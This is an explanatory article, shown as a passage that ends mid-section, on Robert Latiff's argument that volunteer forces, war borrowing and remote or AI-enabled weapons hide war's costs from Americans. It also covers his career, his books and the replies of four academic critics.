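# Robert Latiff on why Americans have stopped paying attention to war, and what technology has to do with it

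## Who Robert Latiff is and how he came to this argument

Robert H. Latiff is a retired United States Air Force major general who teaches the ethics of weapons technology at the University of Notre Dame. He argues that most Americans neither know nor care much about their country's wars because a small number of volunteers fight them, machines keep more and more of those volunteers out of danger, and the government borrows the money to pay for them. He thinks politicians use force too readily because they meet so little resistance at home and because they have faith in new weapons. He has made this case mainly in two books, *Future War* (2017) and *Future Peace* (2022), and has defended it in print against four academic critics.

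### A career in weapons and warning

Latiff studied physics at Notre Dame, took an Army commission there, and stayed for a doctorate in materials science before he began active duty in 1974. According to his official U.S. Air Force biography, *Major General Robert H. Latiff*, he led an infantry platoon in West Germany and then, between 1976 and 1978, served there in ordnance units and commanded a "special weapons" detachment. *Robert Latiff*, his faculty profile at Notre Dame's Reilly Center, where he teaches, describes the detachment as a tactical nuclear weapons unit, meaning one that handled shorter-range nuclear arms intended for a battlefield.

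He transferred to the Air Force in 1980 and spent most of the next 26 years developing and buying technology. At headquarters in the mid-1980s he monitored the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In the late 1990s he ran the program for Joint STARS, a radar aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground. He then commanded the Cheyenne Mountain Operations Center in Colorado, where officers watch for missile and air attacks on North America and must judge quickly whether a warning is real. His last posts were at the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that builds and runs American spy satellites. He directed advanced systems and technology there from 2002, then headed systems engineering and managed the agency's equipment purchasing from late 2003. He retired on November 1, 2006, according to the U.S. Air Force.

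Latiff went straight from the military to Science Applications International Corporation, a large defense contractor, as chief technology officer of its space and geospatial intelligence division. He later joined the boards of several high-technology companies. He still advises corporations, universities and the military as an independent consultant, according to *Major General (Ret) Bob Latiff*, a 2026 University of Colorado speaker page.

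This history matters most when Latiff writes about waste in weapons buying and the power of large defense companies. Walker Mills, a Marine Corps officer who reviewed the first book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Future War*, thought these complaints were old and traced them back at least to *War Is a Racket*, a Marine general's 1935 polemic. But he also thought that Latiff's accusations "carry the weight" of someone who had dealt with acquisitions at the highest level. That seems right, with some reservations. Mills placed this experience "in the last few years", but Latiff had left the military more than a decade before the book appeared. Latiff also still earns money in the industry he criticizes, although his argument goes against his clients' interests, which if anything makes it more credible. More importantly, a man who has bought satellites for the government knows a good deal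 about how the Pentagon spends money, but he has no comparable inside knowledge of why presidents order invasions or why voters put up with them. On those questions, his case depends on the evidence he offers.

### The force he served in

Almost all of Latiff's active service came after the US military became an all-volunteer force in 1973. Before that, the country had relied on the draft for most of the time since 1940. The Vietnam War made the draft hated, partly because college deferments let many better-off young men avoid it. Richard Nixon promised to end it in his 1968 presidential campaign, and in 1970 a commission under Thomas Gates, a former defense secretary, recommended a volunteer force with better pay. The commission rejected the objection that such a force would encourage military adventures abroad and make civilians less concerned about the use of force. The government's authority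 to draft men lapsed in mid-1973. Latiff's complaint is largely that the commission was wrong to reject that objection.

The share of Americans in the military has fallen since the Second World War. By Defense Department counts, about 12 million people, nearly 9 percent of the population, were in the armed forces when that war ended. In 1968, at the height of the Vietnam War, about 3.5 million served, a little under 2 percent. Today about 1.3 million serve on active duty, or roughly 0.4 percent, and the reserves and National Guard bring the total to about 0.6 percent. The philosopher Ryan Jenkins, one of Latiff's four critics, uses the rounder figure of approximately one percent in *Cheap War and What It Will Do* (2022).

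The end of the draft does not explain the whole decline. The population has grown by about two thirds since 1968 while the force has shrunk by more than half, and a conscript force of 1.3 million would be just as small a share of the country as the present one. Ending the draft in 1973 changed who might have to go. Under the draft, a family with no interest in the military could still lose a son to it, a risk that now falls only on families whose members enlist. Latiff says of a possible war with Iran that "the American people will not go to war, the all-volunteer military will."

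He also watched the public's feelings about soldiers change. In a passage from *Future Peace* that appears in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, he recalls that the military he joined after Vietnam was derided. By his account, its leaders rebuilt trust and competence over the next decade, and the Reagan buildup and the 1991 victory over Iraq raised its standing further. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, respect became what he calls "unhealthy, unquestioning veneration". He thinks neither extreme is good for the country. People can admire the troops without knowing where they are or what they are doing there. This history is one man's recollection, but it explains why a career officer would complain that soldiers get too much praise.

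### From a course to two books

Latiff's argument took shape in an undergraduate philosophy course on the ethics of emerging weapons technologies, which he began teaching at Notre Dame in 2010. According to *Technology as a Challenge to Peace* (Latiff, 2022), the students used the law of armed conflict and just war theory to examine drones, autonomous weapons (which can select and attack targets without a further human decision), lasers, neuroscience, and drugs or devices to enhance soldiers.

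Just war theory is a long tradition of moral thought that covers two separate questions. *Jus in bello*, "justice in war", concerns how people fight. Its main rules are that soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians, and that an attack's harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to its military value. *Jus ad bellum* concerns the decision to go to war at all. The usual conditions are a just cause, a right intention, a decision by a legitimate authority and a reasonable chance of success. The war's expected good must also outweigh its harm, and leaders must have exhausted the alternatives. A country can follow one set of rules and break the other, for example if its pilots take every care to spare civilians in a war it was not justified in starting.

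The course dealt mostly with the conduct of war, and so did Latiff's early writing for the public. In March 2013 he and Patrick McCloskey published *With Drone Warfare, America Approaches The Robo-Rubicon* (2013) in the Wall Street Journal. They argued that the armed forces were drifting toward autonomous weapons for financial and tactical reasons that had little to do with ethics. Personnel already took half the defense budget. Latiff and McCloskey cited a projection by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, that personnel would take all of it by 2039 if those costs kept growing at the same rate and the budget rose only with inflation. No government would let that happen, so the armed forces would need a cheaper substitute for soldiers, and many robots cost a tenth of what it takes to keep a soldier in the field. The tactical reason was that American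 operators could not count on an unbroken radio link to their unmanned weapons against Iran, North Korea or China, and a weapon that has lost its link is helpless unless it can act alone.

Latiff and McCloskey wanted a debate before this happened. The Reilly Center summarized their article as a call for military decision-makers, think tanks, politicians and the public to discuss the limits of research and the deployment of such weapons. The public came last on that list, but Latiff has given it steadily more emphasis since.

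Most of *Future War*, which Latiff wrote in 2015 and 2016, surveys new weapons and the moral problems they raise. Short fictional scenes introduce its parts. In one, a young soldier takes orders from a robot squad leader, and in another, a soldier uses drugs to forget what happened in combat. Sean Thompson, an Air Force captain who reviewed the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, was surprised that a book with that title discussed just war theory so fully. He also highlighted a worry that political and military leaders may become more willing to go to war if machines take over the dangerous work.

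At the end of the book, Latiff turns from weapons to policy. He calls for tighter limits on committing troops, mandatory national service, and a replacement for the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force. Congress passed that law to let the president pursue those behind the September 11 attacks, but later presidents stretched it to cover much else. In his last chapter, "A Concluding Plea", Latiff appeals to citizens and deplores how little most Americans had sacrificed during nearly two decades of war. He recalls a student remarking in class that many of the people in uniform whom crowds line up to applaud run about the same risk as a convenience-store clerk in a rough neighborhood. According to Penguin Random House's page for the paperback, *Future War* (2018), Latiff calls the relationship between the military and the public "broken".

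Neither officer liked these chapters much. Thompson thought they "border on diatribe" and string together unrelated anecdotes about politicians, journalists and generals who had failed to inform the country. Mills, in The Strategy Bridge, found Latiff strong on ideals but weak on practical policy, with a list of proposals and no account of how to pay for them. The criticism is fair, though limited. Latiff adds his complaint about the inattentive public at the end of *Future War*, and very little of the book before that depends on whether he is right about it.

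Latiff had not planned a second book, but the first had left him with questions about the justification of war, according to a 2022 report by the University of Notre Dame. He wrote *Future Peace* between 2018 and 2020, partly as a fellow of the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study, where he worked on the risk of inadvertent war and on how citizens and officials might influence decisions to use force. The first book covered technologies from gene editing to killer satellites, while *Future Peace* concentrates on artificial intelligence in command-and-control and decision-support systems, the networks and software that commanders use to learn what is happening, weigh their options and send orders. Such a system can be dangerous even if it never fires a weapon, because it may rush the person who does.

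Latiff says *Future War* was more about *jus in bello* and *Future Peace* is mostly about *jus ad bellum*. This shift changes the public's role in his argument. Engineers, lawyers and officers can do a great deal to make a weapon better at distinguishing soldiers from civilians, even if voters take no interest. But elected leaders decide whether to go to war, and if voters take no interest in that decision, one of the main checks on it is gone. Latiff told the university that many Americans had become "fairly blasé" about distant conflicts, and urged them to demand answers from Congress. He also now has to show that a weapon's existence, or the public's indifference, brings about wars that would not otherwise have happened, which is harder than describing what a weapon does.

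The book came out on March 1, 2022, less than a week after Russia invaded Ukraine. In the University of Notre Dame Press's announcement the month before, *The Fight for More Ethical Technology in “Future Peace”*, Latiff said he wanted readers to see that "we, collectively, are not paying enough attention" when complex technology influences war and leaders' motives for using force. A paperback is due on December 15, 2026, according to Ingram Academic's distributor listing, *Future Peace* (2026).

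### The critics, and Latiff since

The most searching discussion of *Future Peace* is a symposium in *Existenz*, a journal of philosophy, religion, politics and the arts. It grew out of an "author meets critics" session, where scholars question a writer about a recent book. The issue is dated Spring 2022, but the journal didn't publish the critics' essays until February 2024, so some contributors discuss the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023.

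George Lucas (2022) of the United States Naval Academy, in *From Future War to Future Peace*, doubts that technology causes wars at all but agrees wholeheartedly that the public is disengaged. Jenkins, of California Polytechnic State University, accepts that cheaper wars are more likely and proposes a national vote tied to a draft. Patrick Bratton (2022), who teaches at the Army War College, asks in *Accidental Escalation and Future of War and Peace* what good American restraint would do if other powers showed none. Gregory Reichberg (2022) of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, in *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial Intelligence*, finds Latiff's reasoning plausible but asks for evidence. Latiff answered all four in the same issue, conceded several points, and wrote that their comments had in some cases changed his thinking.

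Outside the university, he has joined the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, one of the best-known organizations that warn about dangerous technology. The Bulletin announced his appointment in *Welcoming new board members* (2019). The board sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe. In 2026 he spoke at the Conference on World Affairs, a public forum at the University of Colorado.

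Despite his warnings, Latiff does not expect anyone to keep artificial intelligence out of the armed forces. He told *WIRED* in 2025 that it is "like electricity", and he had already written in *Existenz*, in reply to Reichberg, that banning it in weapons would be neither feasible nor advisable. He asks instead for strict rules on testing and use, and for a public that takes enough interest in war to make its leaders explain themselves.

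## How Latiff thinks the costs of war are hidden

Latiff never sets his argument out in order. He spreads it over two books and several essays, among much else about cyberattacks, satellites and schooling. Put together, it comes to this:

1. Few American families have anyone who might have to fight.
2. The government borrows the money for its wars, so nobody gets a bill.
3. Remote warfare, which uses drones, missiles or cyber tools to keep one's own soldiers far from danger, cuts American casualties and makes war look cheap.
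4. Americans praise all troops as heroes instead of asking what they are doing, and treat people who object as disloyal.
5. Arms makers gain from high military spending, and so do politicians who want defense jobs in their districts.
6. Leaders who know little about military technology trust it too much.
7. Politicians therefore risk little when they choose force.

The first six claims are independent of one another. Volunteer troops, borrowing and remote weapons all reduce the burden of war that voters feel. Hero worship quiets people who might still object, while defense money and faith in technology give leaders reasons to favor force. Latiff could be wrong about one or two claims and still be right that politicians risk little.

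### Who fights and who pays

Latiff makes his fullest argument about families in *Committed to the Fight?* (2022), an essay on military service. He writes that while volunteers fought, everyone else went on with shopping, social media and entertainment. He reports that 40 percent of voters in the 2018 election season did not know that American troops were still fighting in Afghanistan. He also cites surveys of people aged 18 to 29 in which a majority supported using the military in various crises, but only 15 percent were willing to serve.

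Latiff doesn't name these polls, and the one about young people proves little, since people often support a service, such as a fire brigade, without wanting to join it. The Afghanistan figure matters more, because voters can't punish a president for a war they think is over. But disengagement doesn't imply approval. Latiff notes that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan continued even though polls showed Americans opposed them. People can dislike a war and still vote based on taxes or health care. In Latiff's view, the volunteer force gave one administration after another "carte blanche".

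Latiff puts only part of the blame on citizens. In the University of Notre Dame's *New book addresses dangers of technological warfare* (2022), he also points to distance, poor civics teaching and the government's deliberate silence about many deployments.

In the essay, Latiff also makes the bolder claim that a professional military with few ties to the public must look after its own survival, and that "one way to demonstrate" its relevance "is to fight wars". He gives no case in which officers pushed for a war for this reason. The closest he comes to evidence is a remark he quotes in *Future Peace* from a soldier who felt that the Army had come to define itself by its wars. That remark describes how soldiers see themselves and doesn't show that officers lobbied for an invasion.

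The claim about money has better support. According to the Costs of War Project's *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026), the federal government spent or committed more than $8 trillion on these wars through 2021, and borrowed most of it. The total excludes future interest on that borrowing. Divided among roughly 130 million American households, $8 trillion comes to about $60,000 each. If Congress had raised the money through taxes as it went, the average household would have paid about $3,000 more a year for two decades, and voters would very likely have noticed. Instead Congress cut taxes four times after 2001, as Savell, a Brown University researcher, points out in Ocean State Media's *True cost of Iran war far exceeds Pentagon's $25 billion claim* (2026).

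Borrowing does not hide every cost of war. Savell also cites a colleague's estimate that the 2026 war with Iran had cost Americans about $32 billion extra for gasoline and diesel, which drivers could see at every fill-up. But they saw it after the fighting had started, and a cost restrains a leader only if the leader expects it beforehand and expects to be blamed for it.

### Machines in place of soldiers

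Reichberg explains most clearly how Latiff thinks remote and autonomous weapons affect this calculation. If fewer of a country's own troops are in danger, its leaders worry less about public reaction and so need less reason to order the use of force. A Booklist review on Knopf Doubleday's page for *Future War* highlights Latiff's report that a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking US military officer, feared that going to war had become too easy.

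Bratton traces the hope of easy victory to the "revolution in military affairs" of the 1990s, when enthusiasts promised that sensors, stealth aircraft and precise long-range weapons would allow surgical strikes with few casualties. Critics warned at the time that policymakers would go to war more often if they thought it was easy. Bratton thinks reviving that warning may be Latiff's most important contribution. Precise weapons, a volunteer force and distant battlefields turn war into something like a spectator sport.

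In a Hoover Institution discussion, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider said two beliefs have dominated American military thinking for 30 years, that technology brings revolutions in warfare and that Americans will support a war only if no Americans die in it. Leaders who hold the second belief plainly fear the public, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that the public is indifferent. Both can be true if people ignore a war until Americans die in it, because remote weapons prevent most of those deaths. Even Lucas, who denies that technology causes wars, agrees that machines and volunteers together insulate the public from the results of its leaders' policies.

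Latiff worries that drones lead to wars that leaders would have avoided had they expected to lose pilots. If a war would have happened anyway, a drone that spares a pilot is a benefit.

### Heroes and dissenters

Latiff respects soldiers but distinguishes that respect from militarism, the habit of treating international problems as military ones first. In the *Future Peace* excerpt that Engadget published, he complains that diplomacy has become an afterthought and that people now call budget deficits and population trends "national security" issues. He also objects to calling everyone in uniform a "warfighter", including those who sit at desks or operate satellites.

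In *Existenz*, Latiff asks why Americans regard all military personnel as heroes, even those who never see combat, but suspect people of disloyalty when they argue for peace. *Future Peace* describes historical figures whom governments mistreated or jailed for opposing war. Hero worship helps hide the costs of war by moving the political risk from the leader who starts a war to the critic who questions it. If the soldiers are heroes, an attack on their mission can sound like an attack on them, so a cautious politician will keep quiet. Latiff thinks people who admire soldiers should want to know why anyone is so eager to send them to fight.

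The evidence for this is weaker. Latiff relies on polls that rank the military among the country's most respected institutions, and on his own memories of how attitudes changed. These show that Americans admire soldiers, but not that admiration silences anyone. Some moments do fit. Representative Barbara Lee, fearing a war with no exit, cast the only vote against the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force, as Mills recalls in The Strategy Bridge. But the vote came days after the September 11 attacks, and most of her colleagues may simply have believed in the measure. Americans also later turned against the Iraq war without thinking any less of the troops, so admiration evidently did not stop them from disapproving, though it may have made their disapproval easier for politicians to ignore.

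### Who gains from the spending

President Eisenhower used the phrase "military-industrial complex" in 1961 for the shared interest of arms makers, the armed forces and politicians in high military spending. Latiff believes public disengagement lets them pursue that interest unchecked. According to Kirkus Reviews, he argues in *Future War* that an inattentive public allows politicians to vote for bloated defense budgets because they create jobs at home. In his later book *Future Peace*, he writes of the "utter wastefulness" of such spending, a phrase the University of Notre Dame Press used to announce the book.

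In *The American Warfare State* (2014), the political scientist Rebecca Thorpe found that the defense industry had spread during and after the Second World War into many rural and semi-rural areas that came to depend on it. Legislators from those areas had strong reasons to support military spending whatever the country's security needs. This supports Latiff's view of budgets, but it does not show that the same legislators want wars, since a shipyard earns its money by building submarines whether or not they ever fire. Thorpe connects the spending to war by arguing that a president who already has a large permanent arsenal does not have to ask Congress to pay for one before starting military action. Latiff thinks that having weapons in stock tempts leaders to use them. He quotes the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who said that the decision to drop the atomic bomb "was implicit in the project".

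Mills objects that the complaint is old and the remedies come without a budget, but these objections do little to weaken this part of Latiff's argument. An old complaint can still be true, and Latiff can show that defense jobs influence votes without a budget for his remedies. Mills is right that Latiff doesn't say how to pay for his plan, which would cut back private military contractors such as Blackwater and move many of their tasks to the State Department and a new reserve force.

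### Faith in technology

Latiff thinks American leaders trust weapons too much because weapons have so often worked. Radar, nuclear bombs, stealth aircraft and precision-guided munitions all helped the United States win, and leaders came to assume that engineers would always supply whatever the next war needed. Few leaders understand the technology they rely on. In a passage of *Future War* (page 145) that Mills and Lucas both cite, Latiff fears that "ill-informed politicians speaking platitudes" will take the country into wars it cannot win.

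Latiff's main historical example is Vietnam. Drawing on the historian Barbara Tuchman, he describes leaders who exaggerated the threat, believed American force could settle any conflict, dismissed contrary evidence and hardly thought about what they were doing. He finds the present eerily similar.

Mills gives more recent examples of lawmakers' ignorance of technology. At a 2018 hearing a senator asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money if its users did not pay, and at another a member of Congress asked the head of Google about the iPhone, which Apple makes. These exchanges do not show that leaders trust weapons too much, because people who do not understand a machine may just as easily distrust it. To show that, Latiff would have to compare what leaders expected from a weapon with what it did.

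### Why politicians risk so little, and the case of Iraq

Latiff thinks that an uninterested public gives Congress little reason to restrain the president, and that many newer weapons make it easier to bypass Congress. According to *How Has War Shaped American Democracy?* (Crawford and Evangelista, 2025), Harold Koh, a legal scholar who served in the Obama administration, observed that the government usually acted with special forces, artificial intelligence and cyberweapons, all of which the executive can use alone.

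They also report that American forces carried out 529 air strikes in the first five months of Donald Trump's second term, against 555 in Joe Biden's four years. The increase in pace shows how freely a president can now use force. But Biden had the same volunteer military, much the same weapons and the same ability to borrow, so those conditions permitted the strikes but don't explain the difference between the two presidents.

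Latiff's own example is the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq was no credible threat, he writes in *Existenz*, yet Americans let politicians whip up a "war fervor" and send soldiers to fight. Thousands died, the country spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and Americans were no better off. In *Future War* he called the leaders' case for the invasion a "stunning display of dishonesty" (page 145, as Mills quotes it). The war fits much of his argument about hidden costs. Volunteers did the fighting, and Congress cut taxes two months after the invasion instead of raising them. The easy victory over Iraq in 1991 had also shown off American technology and encouraged leaders to expect another easy win.

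Other parts of the Iraq war fit Latiff's argument badly. It was a large ground war, so remote weapons do little to explain it. The public was also attentive in early 2003, when the coming invasion dominated the news. Latiff says people ignore what doesn't affect them until they think it does, and then demand action with too little thought. That is plausible, but it would mean the country lacked skepticism more than attention. Voters did eventually punish politicians. President Bush won re-election in 2004, but Republicans lost both houses of Congress in 2006, when Iraq was a leading issue. Latiff accepts that this can be slow, and says that in Vietnam and in the Soviet war in Afghanistan it took time before the burden became more than the aggressor would bear. Iraq best supports him on how long a war can last before voters hold anyone responsible.

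### "Cheap war"

Jenkins restates all this in economic terms. When the price of something falls, people want more of it, and he thinks this is also true of war. He takes his title from the law professor Eugene Volokh, who predicted in 1995 that the internet would strengthen fringe groups by making it cheap to reach an audience.

Although the price of war in dollars has climbed into the trillions, he argues that the people who can affect the decision to fight now feel less of the burden. Borrowing passes the bill to future taxpayers, and a small group of volunteers takes the physical risk. The public loses interest, so politicians risk little by threatening or starting a war. He adds that the arrangement is unfair as well as dangerous, because it pushes the burden onto vulnerable people whom most voters never see. Latiff accepted this account in his reply and repeated that war becomes more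 likely as it becomes easier to bear.

War differs slightly from an ordinary purchase, because a shopper who finds a lower price still pays it, while a president who borrows for a war and sends volunteers passes nearly all of the cost to others. Economists call such a cost an externality, and their usual example is a factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river. The owner will pollute less if he has to pay for the damage. Latiff and Jenkins likewise want the cost of a war to fall on the people who choose it.

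A small example shows how this could work. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a president is considering a limited war and cares only about votes. The war would win 2 million votes from people who want action. It would also lose some:

- One in ten voters with a close relative who might have to fight would turn against the president.
- Each expected American death would turn 200 voters.
- Each $100 of extra tax per household would turn 100,000 voters.

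At the start, 20 million voters have a relative at risk, the generals expect 5,000 deaths, and the war would add $1,000 to each household's taxes. A volunteer force reduces the number of voters with a relative at risk to 3 million, remote weapons reduce expected deaths to 500, and borrowing removes the tax increase.

| Change from the starting point | Votes lost over family ties (millions) | Over deaths | Over taxes | Total lost | Does the president go to war? |
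|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | No |
| Volunteers only | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | No |
| Remote weapons only | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 | No |
| Borrowing only | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 | No |
| Remote weapons and borrowing | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.1 | No |
| Volunteers and remote weapons | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Volunteers and borrowing | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.3 | Yes |
| All three | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |

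The enemy and the aims are the same in every row. Even if remote weapons doubled the war's price in dollars, the last row would not change, because no voter is paying. If an attack on the United States made the war worth 10 million votes, the president would fight in every row. Hiding the costs changes the decision only for wars that a leader could reasonably decline, which are the ones Latiff objects to.

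With these figures, the president never goes to war if there is no volunteer force. If each death turned 600 voters instead of 200, having no remote weapons would also be enough to keep the president from ever going to war. Which change matters most depends on how strongly voters react to each cost, which Latiff doesn't estimate.

### Too many causes

Bratton, one of Latiff's critics, praises *Future Peace* as a survey but lists the causes of violence Latiff gives in it: fascination with technology, the arms industry, competition for resources, climate change, nationalism, militarism, the media and poor education. He asks how these are linked and whether some matter more than others. Jenkins, another critic, finds too many links, if anything, and writes that "everything refers to and relies upon everything else". He worries that readers will give up because the problems look too large and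 the solutions too remote.

Latiff replies that of course "they are all important, or else I would not have mentioned them." He then says that arms control needs only political will, while better education or a return to conscription would probably take generations. This ranks the problems by how quickly someone could fix them, which is useful but is not what Bratton asked.

Latiff's own account gives some basis for ranking the causes he names. He blames poor education for American militarism partly because of studies from 1948 to 1958, collected by the sociologist Seymour Lipset, that connected little schooling with intolerance and extreme nationalism. Far more Americans finish high school and college today than in the 1950s. If schooling mattered as much as Latiff suggests, the country should have become less militaristic since then, but he believes it has become more so.

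## Do new weapons make war more likely?

Latiff's critics disagree more about weapons than about any other cause of war he names. Jenkins assumes in his "cheap war" analysis that technology that makes war easier to bear will lead to more of it. Lucas calls this a widespread fallacy. He thinks Latiff describes very well how technology changes the way people fight, but gives almost no evidence that it changes how often they fight.

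### Lucas's objection

Lucas thinks wars have political and economic causes. Two governments quarrel, and either they reach a compromise or one of them grows frustrated or desperate enough to attack. The number of wars therefore depends on how able and willing people are to settle their disputes. Weapons affect what happens once a war starts, including how many people die and often who wins. Lucas gives the early modern example of Galileo's telescope, which let the Venetian navy spot enemy ships sooner. Lucas sees no sign that it led to more naval wars.

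Lucas says nobody can name a war fought because drones or precision-guided weapons existed. American precision bombs helped drive Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, but the war began because Saddam Hussein had invaded. Lucas likens the war in Ukraine to First World War trench fighting with digital upgrades, and Hamas used fairly conventional weapons when it attacked Israel in October 2023.

He can, however, point to one war that technology may have prevented, a third world war between the United States and the Soviet Union. During the Cold War each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, and many people think this kept them from fighting. Lucas adds that conflict instead took forms such as proxy wars and insurgencies, often fought with primitive weapons. Because hydrogen bombs were too destructive to use, American planners turned in the 1970s toward smaller, more accurate weapons.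 Lucas credits these with sparing many soldiers and civilians in wars that would have happened anyway.

Lucas's challenge is hard to meet because a historian would have to show what leaders would have done without the weapon, which Lucas himself says is difficult. But for the same reason, he can't show that the number of wars would have been the same. His nuclear example also weakens his case. If fear of hydrogen bombs kept leaders out of a war they would otherwise have fought, then weapons do affect how often wars happen, and a weapon that makes war look less frightening could make it more likely.

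### How far Latiff retreats

Latiff answers that he "could not agree more" that wars have political causes. He is not sure he ever said outright that technology causes more of them, and if he did, he "sent the wrong message". He does believe that leaders' unquestioning faith in new weapons contributes to their decisions to fight, though he admits this is hard to prove.

This concession is smaller than it sounds. Latiff has given up the idea that technology causes wars by itself, which he may never have held, but he still thinks leaders with certain weapons will fight more often, which is the claim Lucas attacked. On page 3 of *Future Peace*, in a line that Jenkins quotes, Latiff had written that new technologies "make war easier and are making matters worse". He could defend even that sentence, since something can become easier without becoming more common. But elsewhere in the same reply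 he repeats that conflict is more likely when it is cheaper, and tells Bratton that spreading such weapons to many countries probably makes conflict more likely.

Latiff says only that nuclear weapons are a special case, but he has a better answer about precision weapons. He accepts that they spare civilians but suspects that their accuracy may lead militaries to use them more. If a bomb kills a third as many bystanders but air forces drop three times as many bombs, just as many bystanders die. His evidence is a forecast that world spending on precision weapons would grow by almost 6 percent a year from 2022 to 2030. That forecast does not explain why militaries use the weapons, and Latiff leaves open whether they are used more because they are accurate or sell more because there are more wars.

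Latiff treats faith in weapons and the shrinking burden of war as separate points, but they may do the most harm together. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) draws on a theory of bargaining in which each side compares a settlement with what it expects to get from a war, minus the burden of fighting it.

Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100. The stronger one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won. Fighting is then worth 40 to the stronger country (60 minus 20) and 20 to the weaker one (40 minus 20). Both would accept any settlement that gives the stronger country between 40 and 80 and the weaker one the rest.

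| The stronger country | Least it will accept | Most the weaker country will give | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges its chances correctly and expects to pay 20 | 40 | 80 | Yes |
| Has remote weapons that cut its cost to 5 | 55 | 80 | Yes |
| Wrongly thinks it has a 90 percent chance | 70 | 80 | Yes |
| Has remote weapons and overrates its chances | 85 | 80 | No |

Neither the cheap weapons nor the overconfidence would start this war on its own. Overconfidence alone could start it if the weaker country had less to fear from fighting and so offered less. In every row of the table, the two countries are quarreling over land, the kind of cause Lucas has in mind. Latiff can agree with Lucas about what starts the quarrel and still hold that weapons affect how often quarrels end in war.

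### Putin's missiles and Israel's fence

Latiff's main example of misplaced faith is Vladimir Putin. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine, he writes, Putin gleefully announced new missiles that would make Russia unstoppable. Putin had also said that whichever country led in artificial intelligence would rule the world. Latiff argues that if Putin believed all this, it may have influenced his decision to invade.

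The dates fit Latiff's argument poorly. His footnote dates the remark about artificial intelligence to September 2017, and Putin unveiled the best-known missiles in March 2018, almost four years before the invasion. Putin did praise a hypersonic missile test in December 2021, so Latiff is not entirely wrong about the timing. More importantly, several of these missiles are meant to deliver nuclear warheads. They may have made Putin more confident that NATO would stay out, but he sent tanks and infantry toward Kyiv and evidently expected little resistance, misjudging Ukraine and his own army more than any missile.

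Latiff also thinks that Israel's belief in its technology may have given it a false sense of invulnerability before October 2023. Israel had lined its border with Gaza with cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns, and Hamas knocked out many of them on the first morning of the war. If Latiff is right, Israel's leaders neglected a threat because they trusted these systems, which made it easier for Hamas to attack. This supports his view that people rely too much on machines, but because Israel did not start the war, it doesn't support the claim that machines make leaders more willing to attack.

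### Can Lucas have it both ways?

Lucas does not blame technology for war, but he calls the combination of low casualties and a volunteer force "sinister" because a public insulated from war is content to let its leaders imagine that a show of force is simpler than diplomacy.

This seems inconsistent with Lucas's denial that technology affects how often wars occur. By his own account, the number of wars depends on how willing leaders are to compromise. If low casualties let leaders try less hard to compromise, the weapons that keep casualties low will lead to some more wars. Lucas could reply that by "cause" he means something governments fight about, and that nobody fights about drones. That would make his two views consistent, but he would have to give up his claim about the frequency of wars.

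### Underestimated costs and accidents

Bratton considers the question in terms of the losses leaders expect from a war, citing the international relations theorists Robert Jervis and Stephen Van Evera. Jervis argued that war is more likely when attacking seems easier than defending, and Van Evera found that leaders who decided on war had commonly underestimated the losses it would bring. The war in Ukraine fits this pattern, since both sides have lost far more than they anticipated.

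But Bratton has taught military officers for twenty years and says he rarely hears one predict an easy war. If American leaders expect fighting to be hard, the same theory implies they should be slower to start it. His observation is useful, but it comes from one man's classrooms, and officers don't make the final decision to go to war. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Army's chief of staff told Congress that occupying the country would take several hundred thousand troops, and the civilians who ran the Pentagon dismissed the estimate. Latiff's complaint is mainly about politicians, whom cautious officers can't always restrain.

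Bratton also thinks that Latiff's greatest worry is accidental escalation, in which a conflict starts or grows without any leader intending it. He quotes a 2008 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which treated it as nearly self-evident that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons". Latiff fears that automation could make this untrue. A system might use force without waiting for a human decision, or rush a commander into an attack that nobody would have chosen on reflection.

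Bratton recommends the work of the political scientist Scott Sagan, who used declassified documents to examine Cold War accidents that could have led to nuclear war. Sagan borrowed two ideas from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial disasters. A system has "interactive complexity" if its parts affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot recognize. It has "tight coupling" if its processes run quickly and cannot tolerate delay. Some failures are inevitable in a complex system, and tight coupling makes it hard to stop small failures from becoming large ones. Latiff, who calls the American military a "giant armed nervous system", describes a system with both properties.

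None of this depends on an indifferent public. An officer may have only a few minutes to judge whether a warning is real, as Latiff once did at Cheyenne Mountain, and even citizens who followed every deployment could not help. Lucas agrees that artificial intelligence increases the risk of accidents and political misperceptions, and he wants engineers to keep testing AI-enabled weapons for as long as the weapons are in use. This is hard to reconcile with his view that technology never affects the frequency of war, since an accidental war would add to the number of wars.

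### Do drones make the public readier for war?

Political scientists have tested part of the argument by asking Americans about imaginary attacks. In Walsh and Schulzke's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), more than 3,000 people recruited online read mock news stories about American plans to use force in Yemen. Each of the 12 versions combined one of three means of attack (drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops) with one of four purposes: fighting terrorists, protecting oil shipments, stopping mass killings, or saving a government from violent overthrow. Walsh and Schulzke randomly assigned about 300 people to each version, so the groups should have differed only in what they had read.

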